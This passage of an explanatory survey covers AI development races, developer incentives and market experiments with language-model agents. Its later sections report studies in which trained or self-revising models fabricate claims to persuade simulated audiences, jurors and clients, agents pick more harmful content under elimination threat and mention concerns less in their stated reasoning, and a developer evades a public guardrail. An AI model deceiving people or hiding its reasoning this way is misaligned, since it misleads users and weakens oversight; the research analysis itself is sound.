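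The experiment may overstate the problem. Participants played against an agent, not a person it represented, and cheating a machine may feel different from cheating its owner. Attitudes also differ between countries. In one-shot games, Americans cooperated less with AI agents than with humans, while people in Japan cooperated equally with both, according to *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*.

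### What an Agent Card shows

Ao and Wu point to the Agent2Agent protocol as a sign that people will be able to see which AI they are dealing with. Google launched this standard for communication between agents in April 2025, and its first stable version appeared in March 2026, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. An agent that follows the protocol publishes an Agent Card, a file that other agents read before deciding whether to work with it.

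Eight of the card's 14 fields are required, including the agent's name, description, version and skills. Naming the organisation that provides the agent is optional. The card has no field for what the agent cannot do. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* allows developers to add extensions, so someone could define a field for behavioural limits, but any entry in it would be an unverified claim by the developer.

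Providers can sign their cards cryptographically. Ghumare (2026) explains in *A2A v1.0* that a signature protects a card against alteration, but the reader must still decide whether to trust the organisation behind the key. Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026) point out in *We Have All the Cards* that a correctly signed card can also contain false claims about the agent. They probed 36.1 million internet domains and found only 310 cards, so even this limited disclosure is rare on the public web.

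In Ao and Wu's model, displaying a moral AI proves commitment because a selfish person can display one only by accepting its limits. If anyone could display the label while remaining free to defect, all selfish people would do so. The label would then carry no information, and cooperation would again require conditional cooperators to make up at least half the population.

Developers can offer some technical proof of their safety limits. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that runs an agent in a protected computing environment together with a guardrail, a program that screens what the agent does. The environment signs a statement of exactly which guardrail code ran, and users can check this statement without seeing the developer's private code. In tests, the check caught every attempt to alter the guardrail,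 the statement or the agent's answer. Responses took about a third longer, and the server cost 18 times as much per hour as a basic one.

Jin and colleagues warn against advertising this as proof of safety. One guardrail they tested caught only 54% of unsafe content, and a dishonest developer can study its public code and design an agent to get around it. Such deliberate evasion is worse than the random failures in Ao and Wu's model, because the developer can choose when the limit fails. A rule against cheating in a business deal would also be much harder to program than a filter for offensive text.

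A legal penalty could make a declared limit credible without proof of the code. In the example, cheating a cooperator brings 5 instead of 3, so an average penalty above 2 for breaking a declared limit would make cheating unprofitable. The Agent2Agent protocol does not include such penalties. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that the protocol leaves the legal relationship between the organisations to be settled elsewhere.

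## Developers in a race: whether competition rewards cutting safety

Developers also copy one another. If a company skips safety tests, releases its product first and prospers, its competitors may skip theirs too, regardless of what users would have preferred. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) modelled this process as a race between development teams.

### The race model

In one model, pairs of teams drawn from a population of 100 race to build an AI system that will dominate some field. A team that takes every safety precaution completes one step of development per round, and a team that skips them completes s steps. The first to finish wins a large prize, and teams that finish together share it. A team that skips precautions has a probability p_r of a disaster that wipes out everything it has earned. Teams compare payoffs and tend to copy more successful teams, following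 the Fermi rule.

In one of Han and colleagues' examples, the prize is 10,000 and a safe team needs 100 rounds to reach it, so the prize is worth 100 per round to that team. Teams also share a benefit of 4 in each round and give up 1 for safety, but the table leaves these amounts out because they are small next to the prize. It shows each team's average payoff per round for s = 1.5 and p_r = 0.6.

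| | Against a safe team | Against an unsafe team |
|---|---|---|
| Safe team | 50 | 0 |
| Unsafe team | 60 | 30 |

An unsafe team finishes in two thirds of the time, which makes the prize worth 150 per round, but it has only a 40% chance of keeping the prize. Its expected payoff per round is therefore 60 against a safe team and 30 against another unsafe team. Each team does better by skipping precautions whatever its rival does, although both would earn more if neither skipped them.

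In general, two safe teams earn more than two unsafe ones if p_r > 1 − 1/s, but selection favours safety only if p_r > 1 − 1/(3s), the threshold above which safety is risk-dominant. For s = 1.5, these thresholds are about 0.33 and 0.78.

| Probability of disaster | Better for both teams | Favoured by selection |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.78 | Safe | Safe |
| 0.33 to 0.78 | Safe | Unsafe |
| Below 0.33 | Unsafe | Unsafe |

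Han and colleagues conclude that when the prize is close, regulation is needed only in the middle region. Teams choose safety anyway above that region, and safety rules would slow useful innovation below it.

That last recommendation is based only on the developers' winnings. In the time two safe teams take to finish one race, two unsafe teams can run one and a half. At a disaster risk of 0.2, the unsafe teams keep 20% more prize money over that time than safe teams, but they also cause 0.6 disasters on average. If each disaster does the public more harm than a third of the prize, society loses overall. Han and colleagues report that their regions stay the same when a disaster also hurts the other team, but that result does not cover harm to people outside the race.

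Even at high risk, an industry that has become unsafe is slow to recover, because a lone safe team loses every race and earns nothing. At a risk of 0.9, safe teams must make up about 18% of the industry before they start to spread. Larger races make the problem worse, since the same calculation puts the upper risk threshold at 0.94 with five teams in each race, compared with 0.78 with two.

Han and colleagues also allow a conditional strategy, in which a team starts out safe and then copies its rival's previous move. This does not help in a short race, because an unsafe rival keeps the half-step lead it gained in the first round. In a long race, the prize is so distant that income along the way matters more, and one bad round makes little difference. With a benefit of 4, a safety cost of 1 and no inspections, selection then favours conditional safety whenever the risk exceeds 0.5. Safety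 also becomes better for both teams above that threshold, so the dilemma disappears.

Inspections in a long race can make developers too cautious, judged by their own payoffs. Suppose inspectors catch an unsafe team in half of all rounds, and its rival then takes that round's whole benefit. At a disaster risk of 0.2, two unsafe teams would earn 1.2 each per round and two safe teams 1 each, yet each team does better by choosing safety, whatever its rival does. Han and colleagues would encourage risk-taking in such cases.

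### Fines, pledges and unequal teams

The same four researchers added incentives in *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2021). They found that punishing unsafe teams can make development safer but can also suppress innovation where the risk is low. Rewarding safe teams avoided this problem in several scenarios because it sped up safe development instead of slowing unsafe development.

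The race example shows how punishment can go too far. At a disaster risk of 0.6, a fine of just over 20 per round on unsafe teams is enough for selection to favour safety. At a risk of 0.2, the fine must exceed 65. A regulator who didn't know the risk and set the fine at 70 would get safe development in both cases, but in the low-risk case each team would earn 10 less per round than if both had skipped precautions.

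*Voluntary Safety Commitments Provide an Escape from Over-Regulation in AI Development* (2022) models teams that choose whether to sign a binding safety pledge, with punishment only for those that sign and then break it. In short races, this led to socially beneficial outcomes at every level of risk. Suppose signatories develop safely with one another but race against anyone who refuses to sign. At a risk of 0.6, two signatories earn 50 each, while a team that refuses earns 30 against anyone, so teams have reason to sign. At a risk of 0.2, two signatories still earn 50 each, but a team that refuses earns 60, so nobody signs. The regulator doesn't need to know the risk as long as the teams do, but it must catch cheats, because at a risk of 0.6 a team gains 10 by breaking its pledge against an honest partner.

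The models so far treat all teams as equally likely to interact. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2022) instead places teams in networks where a few have far more connections than the rest. In these networks, the conflict between private and collective interest was much weaker, and a regulator could change the whole population's behavior by influencing a small number of well-connected teams. This is encouraging for an industry with a few prominent leaders, provided other developers copy them.

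### People in a laboratory race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people run such a race for money. They recruited 471 participants online and analysed the choices of 338, from 172 pairs. Each participant played a company and chose between safe and unsafe development in every round. A safe choice moved the company forward by 1 step and an unsafe one by 1.5, and unsafe choices also paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one.

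The company that was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, or half of that in a tie. But a winner, unlike a loser, could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%.

If both companies always played safe, each could expect to earn 59 units. The table compares this with always playing unsafe and shows the evolutionary model's predictions under strong selection next to what people did from the second round onwards.

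| Maximum risk | Expected earnings if both always play unsafe | Prediction under strong selection | Unsafe choices observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 61 | Nearly all unsafe | 64.0% |
| 60% | 27 | Nearly all unsafe | 55.8% |
| 90% | 7 | Nearly all safe | 56.4% |

For companies that always make the same choice, the risk thresholds in this game are about 13% and 66%, so the experiment had one treatment in each region of the race model. The sharp fall in unsafe play that the theory predicts between 60% and 90% risk didn't happen. Fernández Domingos and Han had preregistered the hypothesis that people would play more safely at the higher risk, but the difference was negligible, at 0.03 standard deviations. People's willingness to gamble in a separate task also didn't predict how often they chose unsafe development.

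Unsafe play was more common in the 10% treatment by about a third of a standard deviation, a difference that was barely statistically significant. However, the researchers added this treatment later, and 69% of its participants came from South Africa, compared with 23% and 43% in the other two. Once they controlled for nationality and other characteristics, the difference was no longer significant.

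The main findings come from exploratory analysis. The clearest is that participants tended to follow their rival. Among those who had just played safe, the odds of playing unsafe next were about 1.9 times as high if the rival had just played unsafe. In the regression planned in advance, which accounts for lasting differences between pairs, the odds were only about 1.3 times as high, and the result narrowly missed statistical significance. Some of the association may therefore reflect pairs in which both players were reckless from the start.

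The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. After a round in which both had played safe, people who were further behind were more likely to turn unsafe, but this was significant in only one of the two main versions of the analysis (p = 0.048 and p = 0.113). After people had played unsafe themselves, the estimate was reversed, with those who were ahead more likely to take another risk.

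Fernández Domingos and Han also fitted an evolutionary model in which players could always be safe, always be unsafe, or start with either choice and then copy their rival's last move. The model best reproduced the small differences between treatments with 5% random changes of strategy and β, which sets how strongly payoffs affect copying, at 0.01. At that β, a player meeting someone 50 units better off copies them with a probability of only 0.62, compared with 0.5 if payoffs had no effect. When payoffs matter this little, the model predicts roughly equal amounts of safe and unsafe play in any treatment, so the fit is weak evidence for the theory. The experiment also didn't test selection directly, because each person played one race and never saw which strategies had succeeded for others.

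### Firms that pay for their accidents

Economists who model AI companies as rational profit-seekers reach more varied conclusions. Tsoy considers a supply chain in which one provider sells access to a language model and several competing firms build products on it, such as customer-service chatbots for travel agencies. When a chatbot insults a customer or gives bad legal advice, the agency loses reputation or pays a fine. Both the provider and the firms can reduce such accidents by collecting more data for safety training. Tsoy's analysis covers frequent, limited errors like these and explicitly excludes catastrophic risks.

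Competition between the firms makes them invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take business from its rivals, which is a gain for the firm but not for the industry as a whole. For five firms whose products are moderately good substitutes (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1), a given cut in accident costs is worth 2.3 times as much to the firm that makes it as to the industry.

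Industry profit is a low standard, however, because it ignores customers. In the same example, the cut is worth 7% less to the firm than to firms and customers together, so the firms still invest slightly too little when customers are counted. They would invest too much only if there were more than seven firms. Even this measure leaves out any harm to customers that the firms don't pay for.

More competitors can make products less safe, because each firm sells less and so has less to gain from preventing accidents. If doubling the safety data halves the accident rate, going from two firms to five lowers the safety training behind each product by about 17%, unless the provider does enough that the firms don't need to add their own. The provider has more reason to do this when it has more customers, because one improvement to its model helps them all.

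But the provider receives only part of the value it creates. Suppose it negotiates half of the gain from each deal under a subscription contract, and 100 of its general-purpose examples are only as useful to the firms as 10 of their own. As long as the firms also do some safety training, the provider collects only about a quarter of the data that would be best for the industry. The firms make up the difference themselves, so their products are just as safe, but making them safe costs more.

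Tsoy also finds that moving part of the existing liability from the firms to the provider changes only the access fee, because the provider passes on the cost. New fines do raise investment if safety training can prevent most of the accidents they punish. If it can't, they mainly make the business less profitable, and investment may fall.

### Newcomers under lighter scrutiny

In Tsoy's model, all firms face the same penalties. *Safety vs. Performance* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt, 2024) instead models a market in which the press and regulators watch an established company more closely than a newcomer. Each company trains on a mixture of examples, some labelled with the most useful answer and some with the safest. The established company needs more of the safe labels to protect its reputation, which makes its product less useful. Users choose whichever product performs better, regardless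 of safety.

A newcomer with a looser safety standard can then win users with much less data. Even if the established company has unlimited data, the newcomer needs only a finite amount, because more data cannot recover the performance that the established company gives up for safety. If performance improves with data at a rate researchers have estimated for language models, the newcomer needs about eight times as much data when the established company gives up half as much performance.

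Jagadeesan and colleagues see a benefit in this result, because strict demands on dominant companies make room for competitors, but also a danger, because those competitors win by being less safe, which could start a race to the bottom. The model does not cover what happens after the newcomer enters. A successful newcomer would attract scrutiny and might have to become safer, which would give the next newcomer the same advantage over it.

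### Developers whose biases cancel out

The most favourable result comes from Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*. They show that a user can do nearly as well as with a perfectly aligned assistant even if every assistant on the market serves its developer's interests. The condition is that some weighted average of the developers' aims comes close to the user's own. In symbols, there must be weights wᵢ of zero or more and a constant c such that

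|w₁U₁ + … + wₖUₖ + c − u| ≤ ε

for every action the user might take and every state of the world. Here u is the value of the outcome to the user, Uᵢ is its value to developer i, and ε is the largest error allowed.

In one of their examples, a doctor consults assistants built by drug companies. Suppose each of two companies values the patient's benefit plus a bonus of 1 whenever the doctor prescribes its own drug. The average of the companies' aims is then the patient's benefit plus 0.5, whichever drug the doctor chooses. The 0.5 therefore doesn't affect the choice, and the biases cancel out.

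In one version of the game, each developer commits to a way of advising users, and the doctor picks the assistant that gives the best results. If one company's assistant always recommends its own drug, the other company can win the doctor over with honest advice, and its drug will reach the patients who need it. Collina and colleagues prove that if some weighted average of the developers' aims is within ε of the doctor's own, then in any equilibrium the doctor does at most 2ε worse than with a perfectly aligned assistant. If the doctor were doing worse than that, any developer could win the doctor over by offering perfectly aligned advice. In equilibrium no developer wants to do so, which means each must like the current outcome at least as much as the aligned one. The current outcome therefore scores at least as well as the aligned one on any weighted average of the developers' aims. Since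 one such average is within ε of the doctor's aims, the doctor loses at most 2ε.

The proof does not guarantee that users are protected from a bias that all developers share. If the best treatment is sometimes no drug, both companies are biased towards prescribing, and no weighting removes this bias. With equal weights, ε is 0.25, and the doctor could lose as much as 0.5, which is half of the bonus that biased each company.

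Collina and colleagues tested how well mixtures of imperfect models can match a target. They had a language model judge 1,000 moral scenarios under one prompt, representing the user, and under 100 rewordings of it, representing developers. The best weighted mixture had about 52% less squared error than the best single rewording. The reduction was 71% to 75% for people's film ratings. Mixtures of nine language models' answers to opinion surveys also matched individual people better than any one model did. These tests measure average error, but the condition limits the largest error. Reworded prompts also tend to err in different directions, while real companies with similar commercial interests may not.

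The theorem also assumes that the user knows how each assistant will behave and makes the best use of its advice. Users for whom checking is difficult are far from this ideal. And because u includes only what the user values, an assistant that helps the user in ways that harm a stranger can count as perfectly aligned.

### Why the models disagree

The disagreement has little to do with whether developers calculate their best strategy or imitate successful rivals. In the race example, a team does better by skipping precautions whatever its rival does, so a perfectly rational team would skip them too. In Tsoy's market, firms that copied their most profitable competitor would also learn to invest in safety.

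The models differ more importantly in how they treat a careful developer that comes second. Tsoy's firms all keep selling, so each one profits from fewer accidents. In the race model, a safe loser gets nothing, even if the winner's system ends in disaster. Suppose instead that when disaster strikes only one team, the other gets the prize. With s = 1.5 and a risk of 0.6, a safe team then earns 60 against an unsafe one instead of 0, and two unsafe teams earn 48 each. Under the replicator equation, safe teams settle at about 55% of the population instead of dying out. Competition is therefore less dangerous where customers can switch to a slower, safer supplier after a failure than where the first success or the first disaster permanently decides the outcome.

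Whether competition rewards safety also depends on the size of the harm. A team in the race can lose only what it has earned, so a disaster ten times as harmful to the public would not change its choice. The firms in Tsoy's model pay for each accident out of continuing sales, which is realistic for rude or incompetent chatbots but not for an accident that costs more than the company is worth. The finding that competition encourages safety investment does not apply to such accidents.

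Jagadeesan and colleagues show that a penalty for unsafe products is not enough if it applies to only some competitors. In their model, users consider only performance, so they move to whichever company faces the weakest penalty.

Collina and colleagues' condition also helps explain why the race turns out badly. The drug companies' biases can offset one another because the companies want different things, but developers in a race all want to be first, so any weighted average of their aims still overvalues speed. Adding another developer with the same aim doesn't bring that average closer to what users want.

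## Experiments that put AI agents under market selection

Researchers have begun running language-model agents through small artificial markets to test whether competition makes AI systems worse. In the simulation by Willis and colleagues, 512 users copied one another's choice of model and attitude. Other experiments act more directly on the agents, which go bankrupt, compete for contracts, or train on the approval of simulated customers.

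### Generations of agents

*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) describes an early example. Twelve agents running on the same language model met in pairs, and one agent in each pair could give part of its holdings to the other, who received double the amount. Everyone would gain if everyone gave, but in any single meeting an agent did better by keeping what it had. No two agents met twice, so giving could benefit the donor only through its reputation. Donors saw how the recipient had recently treated another agent. After 12 rounds, the richer half survived. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies, wrote their own, and joined the survivors for the next game. The experiment ran for ten generations.

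With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, average holdings rose over the generations in only three of the five runs. In those three, first-generation agents gave away between 50% and 54% on average, compared with 44% and 47% in the other two. Vallinder and Hughes suspect a threshold below which cooperation fails, though five runs are too few to establish one. Gemini 1.5 Flash showed no reliable improvement, and GPT-4o agents became less generous.

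These trends might not come from selection. If a language model tends to make strategies more generous when rewriting them, generosity will rise no matter which agents survive, an effect called mutation bias. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, and new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. Vallinder and Hughes say they can't rule out mutation bias.

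### Bankruptcy and mutated prompts

In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment with a control for mutation bias. Twenty agents, all running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered one arithmetic question per round, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936). They differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the question. The first twenty prompts were rewritten versions of a plain instruction to answer arithmetic questions and submit the result.

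Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. In one market, agents paid a fine of 500 for each wrong answer. In the other, errors cost nothing, but agents paid 1 unit for every token (a word or part of a word) they wrote. An agent whose balance fell below zero left the market. To replace it, the researchers picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random and had the language model rewrite that agent's prompt "with variation".

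The agents had no memory and got no feedback, and neither they nor the model that rewrote their prompts was told that agents were paid or could go bankrupt. Any adaptation therefore had to come from which prompts survived.

The neutral control had no payments. In each round, two randomly chosen agents left, and rewritten copies of other randomly chosen agents replaced them. Prompts still varied and passed from parent to offspring, but success did not affect which prompts were passed on. Each condition had ten runs of 25 rounds.

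| Condition | Accuracy, first and last round | Tokens per answer, first and last round |
|---|---|---|
| Errors fined | 37% → 94% | 312 → 443 |
| Tokens charged | 37% → 10% | 309 → 160 |
| Neutral | 38% → 67% | 310 → 383 |

Average losses were about the same in the two markets at the start. Where errors were fined, a right answer earned 100 and a wrong one lost 400, so an agent needed 80% accuracy to break even, and the average agent lost 215 per round. Where tokens were charged, an agent had to keep its answers under 100 tokens to make a profit, and the average agent lost 209. By the end, the first population had passed its break-even point, but the average agent in the second was using 160 tokens and still losing 60 per round. Its answers would probably have become shorter if the experiment had continued.

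Accuracy in the neutral condition rose by 29 percentage points without any selection. With only ten runs, this could be chance (p = 0.117), but it could also mean that the rewriting tends to make prompts more elaborate. The same tendency may explain part of the rise from 37% to 94% in the market with fines, though probably a modest part, because prompts had far fewer chances to drift in about 18 replacements there than in the 50 in the neutral condition. Final accuracy was still significantly higher with fines than in the neutral condition. Token use was not significantly higher, so the increase to 443 tokens can't be attributed to selection.

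The collapse in accuracy to 10% is the more secure result. Agents in the market that charged for tokens went bankrupt at almost the same rate as agents left the neutral condition, so their prompts went through about as many rewrites. Accuracy therefore fell despite any upward drift from the rewriting.

In runs with a fine for errors, the surviving prompts told the agent to work step by step and double-check. Surviving prompts in runs with a token charge included "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory". In eight of the ten runs with a token charge, all the final agents descended from a single founder. Any other quirk in that founder's prompt could have spread along with its brevity, even one unrelated to token use.

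### Why a trait without a price can collapse

Accuracy fell in the token market because it was tied to token use, which had a price, even though wrong answers earned no reward. A language model without a calculator does long multiplication more reliably when it writes out the steps, which takes more tokens. Across all 1,751 agents, the correlation between accuracy and token use was 0.82, and it was nearly as strong within each condition. Biologists call these correlated traits, because selection on one also changes the other.

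The Price equation, used earlier for docility under test, gives the size of the effect. If copies are exact and fitness falls steadily with token use and depends on nothing else, then

change in accuracy / change in token use = covariance of accuracy and token use / variance of token use

When token use and accuracy are measured in standard deviations, the right-hand side is their correlation. A round of selection that lowers token use by one standard deviation therefore lowers accuracy by 0.82 standard deviations, even though the payment rule doesn't include accuracy.

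The same reasoning applies to a safety property. Suppose an assistant that asks for confirmation before sending money is slower than one that doesn't, and users reward speed. Confirmation will then become rarer, even if every user would choose to keep it if asked. A developer who looked only for rewards for unsafe behaviour would find none, because users are rewarding speed.

Paying for the safety property as well may not be enough to preserve it. If the market charges 1 for each standard deviation of token use and pays v for each standard deviation of accuracy, then by the Price equation accuracy changes in proportion to v − 0.82, and token use in proportion to 0.82v − 1. If v is 0.5, accuracy still declines. If v is between 0.82 and about 1.22, agents become more accurate and use fewer tokens. Pilgrim and colleagues suggest testing markets that price both traits but haven't done so.

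Correlations between traits can also improve safety. If assistants that check their work make fewer expensive mistakes, buyers who pay for reliability will get more checking without asking for it.

The experiment doesn't show how often any of this happens. It didn't measure a safety property, and the researchers chose a task where they already knew that the two traits were linked. An agent with a calculator could be both brief and correct, which would weaken the link. The buyers were also unusually undemanding, since they paid 100 even for a wrong answer and never took their questions elsewhere. In terms of the running example, they noticed none of the harm. A service that is wrong nine times out of ten could survive only where people don't check its answers, though Pilgrim and colleagues point out that such places exist.

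The result also doesn't settle the dispute over whether AI is already evolving outside human control, because the researchers built the copying, the mutation and the bankruptcy rule themselves. Pilgrim and colleagues compare agents that take payment for useless answers to the selfish agents Hendrycks describes. Such agents spread in this experiment even though no agent had a motive, a plan or even a memory, which weakens the reassurance that selfish agents would need these to spread.

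### Training on an audience's approval

Markets can also change a model through its training. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over simulated audiences. The models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news articles. The model wrote two versions of each text, and 20 audience members, each simulated by GPT-4o mini with a different biography, chose the version they preferred. Training then made the model more likely to produce text like the version the majority chose. In a second method, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments.

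Messages compete here, and a single model shifts towards those that win. Nothing goes bankrupt or gets copied, so this is training on approval, not selection among copies. It is closer to the human feedback developers already use than to users switching between products.

The table gives the results for text feedback. A win rate of 50% means the trained model did no better than the untrained one. GPT-4o checked the messages for deception, looking for misrepresentation in the sales pitches and invented information in the others.

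| Setting | Model | Win rate against untrained model | Deceptive messages, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% → 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% → 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% → 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% → 5.5% |

Deception increased in five of the six cases, even though the prompts included instructions to stay faithful to the facts. In one example, an untrained model's text didn't mention the material of a watch case, while the trained model's text listed it as silicone, which wasn't in the product description. Populist language in campaign statements also increased, from 26.7% to 29.9% with Qwen and from 23.0% to 25.0% with Llama.

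The figures people quote from the paper sound larger. Its abstract reports 188.6% more disinformation on social media, which is Qwen's rise from 1.7% to 4.8%. The abstract omits Llama's fall. It also pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods.

A second set of tests described audiences by age, income and similar attributes instead of biographies. Across 20 combinations of model, method and type of misconduct, misconduct rose after training in 18 with the first audience and 13 with the second. Even before training, when the models had encountered neither audience, the share of posts flagged as disinformation differed between the two sets of tests, at 1.7% and 2.7% for Qwen and 7.8% and 5.9% for Llama. These differences are as large as many of the changes after training. Training plausibly increases misconduct,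 but the size of the increase is poorly known.

Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, found a much clearer effect in a setting where fabricated claims are easier to detect. Their models acted as prosecutors in historical trials at London's Old Bailey, with a fixed list of evidence, and tried to convince a simulated juror. Training rewarded only the change in the juror's belief. Against a juror who started at a 10% probability of conviction, the smaller of their two main models raised that figure by 49 percentage points before training and 86 after. Fabricated claims per trial rose from about one to more than six.

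The models could also win the juror over with honest techniques such as logical argument, but the reward did not depend on whether a technique was honest. Wei, Desai and colleagues got the best balance by telling the models which techniques were acceptable, training them briefly on honest examples and subtracting points for misconduct. This suggests that a penalty can work when it is part of the training.

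### Bidding for contracts

An agent can also adapt by rewriting its own instructions. In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), two agents bid for the same job, and neither fully meets the client's requirements. In one scenario, a clothing brand needs a website within 14 days for at most $5,000. A junior developer is within budget but needs 21 days, and a senior one can meet the deadline but charges $6,500. The client, played by GPT-4o, sees only what the bidders say about themselves. After a bidding session, one of the agents reflects on the outcome and revises its strategy.

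The table shows six models before and after a single revision, when their instructions neither allowed nor forbade deception.

| Model | Contracts won | Sessions with a false claim | False claims per session |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6% → 48% | 94% → 98% | 3.5 → 3.9 |
| Qwen3-Max | 8% → 44% | 88% → 94% | 3.6 → 3.7 |
| Grok 4 | 10% → 40% | 86% → 90% | 3.3 → 3.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4% → 36% | 90% → 96% | 3.1 → 3.5 |
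| Kimi K2 | 2% → 32% | 88% → 92% | 3.5 → 3.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4% → 20% | 84% → 92% | 3.0 → 3.4 |

Ying and colleagues conclude that deception emerges spontaneously as an evolutionarily stable strategy, one that no rare alternative can displace once everyone uses it. Their experiment doesn't test this, because it has no population in which a strategy could spread, and they didn't introduce a few honest bidders among deceptive ones to see how they fared.

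Deception didn't emerge from the revisions either, because the agents misstated their abilities in at least 84% of sessions before they revised anything. Afterwards they won several times as many contracts while making only 3% to 16% more false claims, so most of the gain probably came from something else, such as a better-organised pitch. Oddly, the client must have turned down both bidders most of the time before the revision, since no model won more than 10% of contracts as the first bidder or more than 4% as the second. The revised agents may have learned to satisfy a client who rarely accepted any bid.

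The evidence that the client couldn't tell is better. Two human experts read 50 of the transcripts and agreed with GPT-4o's choice of winner 96% of the time, so people who saw only the bids would apparently have hired mostly the same agents.

False claims also appear without any training or rewriting. In *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026), agents from twelve models ran competing businesses and emailed one another. Of their 2,583 emails, 12.6% were misaligned, mostly because they stated something false that the sender could have checked. Agents sent more misaligned emails when their stock was low or after receiving one. The rate fell as the simulation went on, and an agent's capability didn't predict whether it would mislead others.

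### A market in which harmful agents lost

*MemeEconomy* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite result. Agents running on ten different models read about a real event, chose a meme about it and posted it to an online community. They tried to collect karma, a score based on the votes a post receives. Some of the memes were harmful, for example because they used slurs or presented invented claims about a public figure as fact. In a tournament, all ten agents competed at once and could see one another's scores.

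| Model | Final karma | Harmful choices |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 74,309 | 21.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 71,752 | 21.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68,781 | 23.3% |
| Mistral Large | 54,465 | 50.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 53,231 | 29.2% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 52,913 | 29.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 51,886 | 62.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 50,827 | 45.8% |
| Gemma3-12B | 39,939 | 87.5% |
| Gemma3-27B | 32,465 | 91.7% |

This follows from the scoring rule. Let b be a meme's basic popularity. Posted to the right community, a harmless meme earns 6b. Moderators remove a harmful one with probability 0.3, in which case it earns nothing and costs the agent 4b. Its expected value is therefore

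0.7 × 6b − 0.3 × 4b = 3b

which is half as much. Harmful memes were somewhat more popular to begin with, with an average b of 850 compared with 757 for the best jokes, but this didn't make up the difference in any of the 98 events used. Sakib and colleagues calculate that harmful memes would become competitive only if moderators removed fewer than about 9% of them. The tournament therefore doesn't show that markets punish harm in general. It shows that harm loses when somebody catches nearly a third of it and charges the agent responsible.

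Harmful choices don't explain the whole ranking either. Sakib and colleagues estimate that Gemma3-27B lost 25,048 karma through such choices. With that karma added back, it would have come fourth, still well behind the top three, so the leaders were also better at the rest of the game. The label "harmful" is also broad. When the researchers sorted 380 harmful choices by hand, they judged 228 merely edgy.

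The penalties hardly changed what the agents did. Agents chose a harmful meme 63.3% of the time after a removal, compared with 34.5% after a round with no removal. But that comparison seems to pool all the agents, and those that post the most harmful memes also have the most removed, so a gap would appear even if no agent reacted to removals. In a more convincing test, the researchers raised the removal probability from 30% to 50% and told the agents so, and harmful choices did not fall.

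Sakib and colleagues rightly take this as a failure of deterrence, but a market can reduce harm without deterring anyone. The average agent in the tournament made harmful choices 46% of the time. If users had copied the agents in proportion to their final karma, and the scores had stayed the same, the average would have dropped to 41% after one round of copying and to about 24% after ten, without any agent changing its behaviour. It could not have fallen below 21.7%, the rate of the least harmful agent.

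Even when agents played alone, a prompt that threatened them with elimination raised the rate of harmful choices in all ten models, by 15 percentage points on average. In a follow-up with three models, adding only the elimination rule, in calm language, raised the rate from 29.6% to 38.8%. Threatening language without the rule did not raise it, and neither did an order to maximise karma. The agents also became less open about their harmful choices. Under normal conditions, GPT-5.1 mentioned a risk or concern every time it chose a harmful meme, but under threat of elimination it did so 43% of the time. Someone monitoring its stated reasoning would therefore have had less warning when harmful choices were more common.

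### What is copied and what is priced

The experiments disagree less than their titles suggest, because they test different things.

| Experiment | What varies | What is copied | Who judges | What is priced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vallinder and Hughes | Strategies for giving | Advice from the richer half, adapted by new agents | The rules of the game | Holdings at the end |
| Pilgrim and colleagues | System prompts | Rewritten prompts of the most profitable agents | A fixed payment rule | Errors in one market, tokens in the other |
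| El and Zou | Messages from one model | Nothing; the model trains on preferred messages | 20 simulated people | Approval |
| Wei, Desai and colleagues | Arguments from one model | Nothing; the model trains on what persuades | A simulated juror | Change in the juror's belief |
| Ying and colleagues | An agent's own instructions | Nothing; the agent rewrites them once | A simulated client who sees only the bids | Winning the contract |
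| Sakib and colleagues | Ten different models | Nothing | A scoring rule with random removals | Popularity, minus a penalty for removed posts |

Only the first two experiments involve copying between agents, and only Pilgrim and colleagues separate selection from mutation bias. The only evidence in these experiments that market selection by itself can make AI agents worse therefore comes from one language model doing arithmetic. The other experiments show how agents behave, or how training changes them, when success depends on a particular judge.

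The last two columns largely predict the outcome. False statements persist or increase when the judge sees only the message and nothing penalizes falsehood, as with the simulated customers, the juror and the client. Accurate or less harmful agents do better when the rule itself detects errors or harm and penalizes the agent for them.

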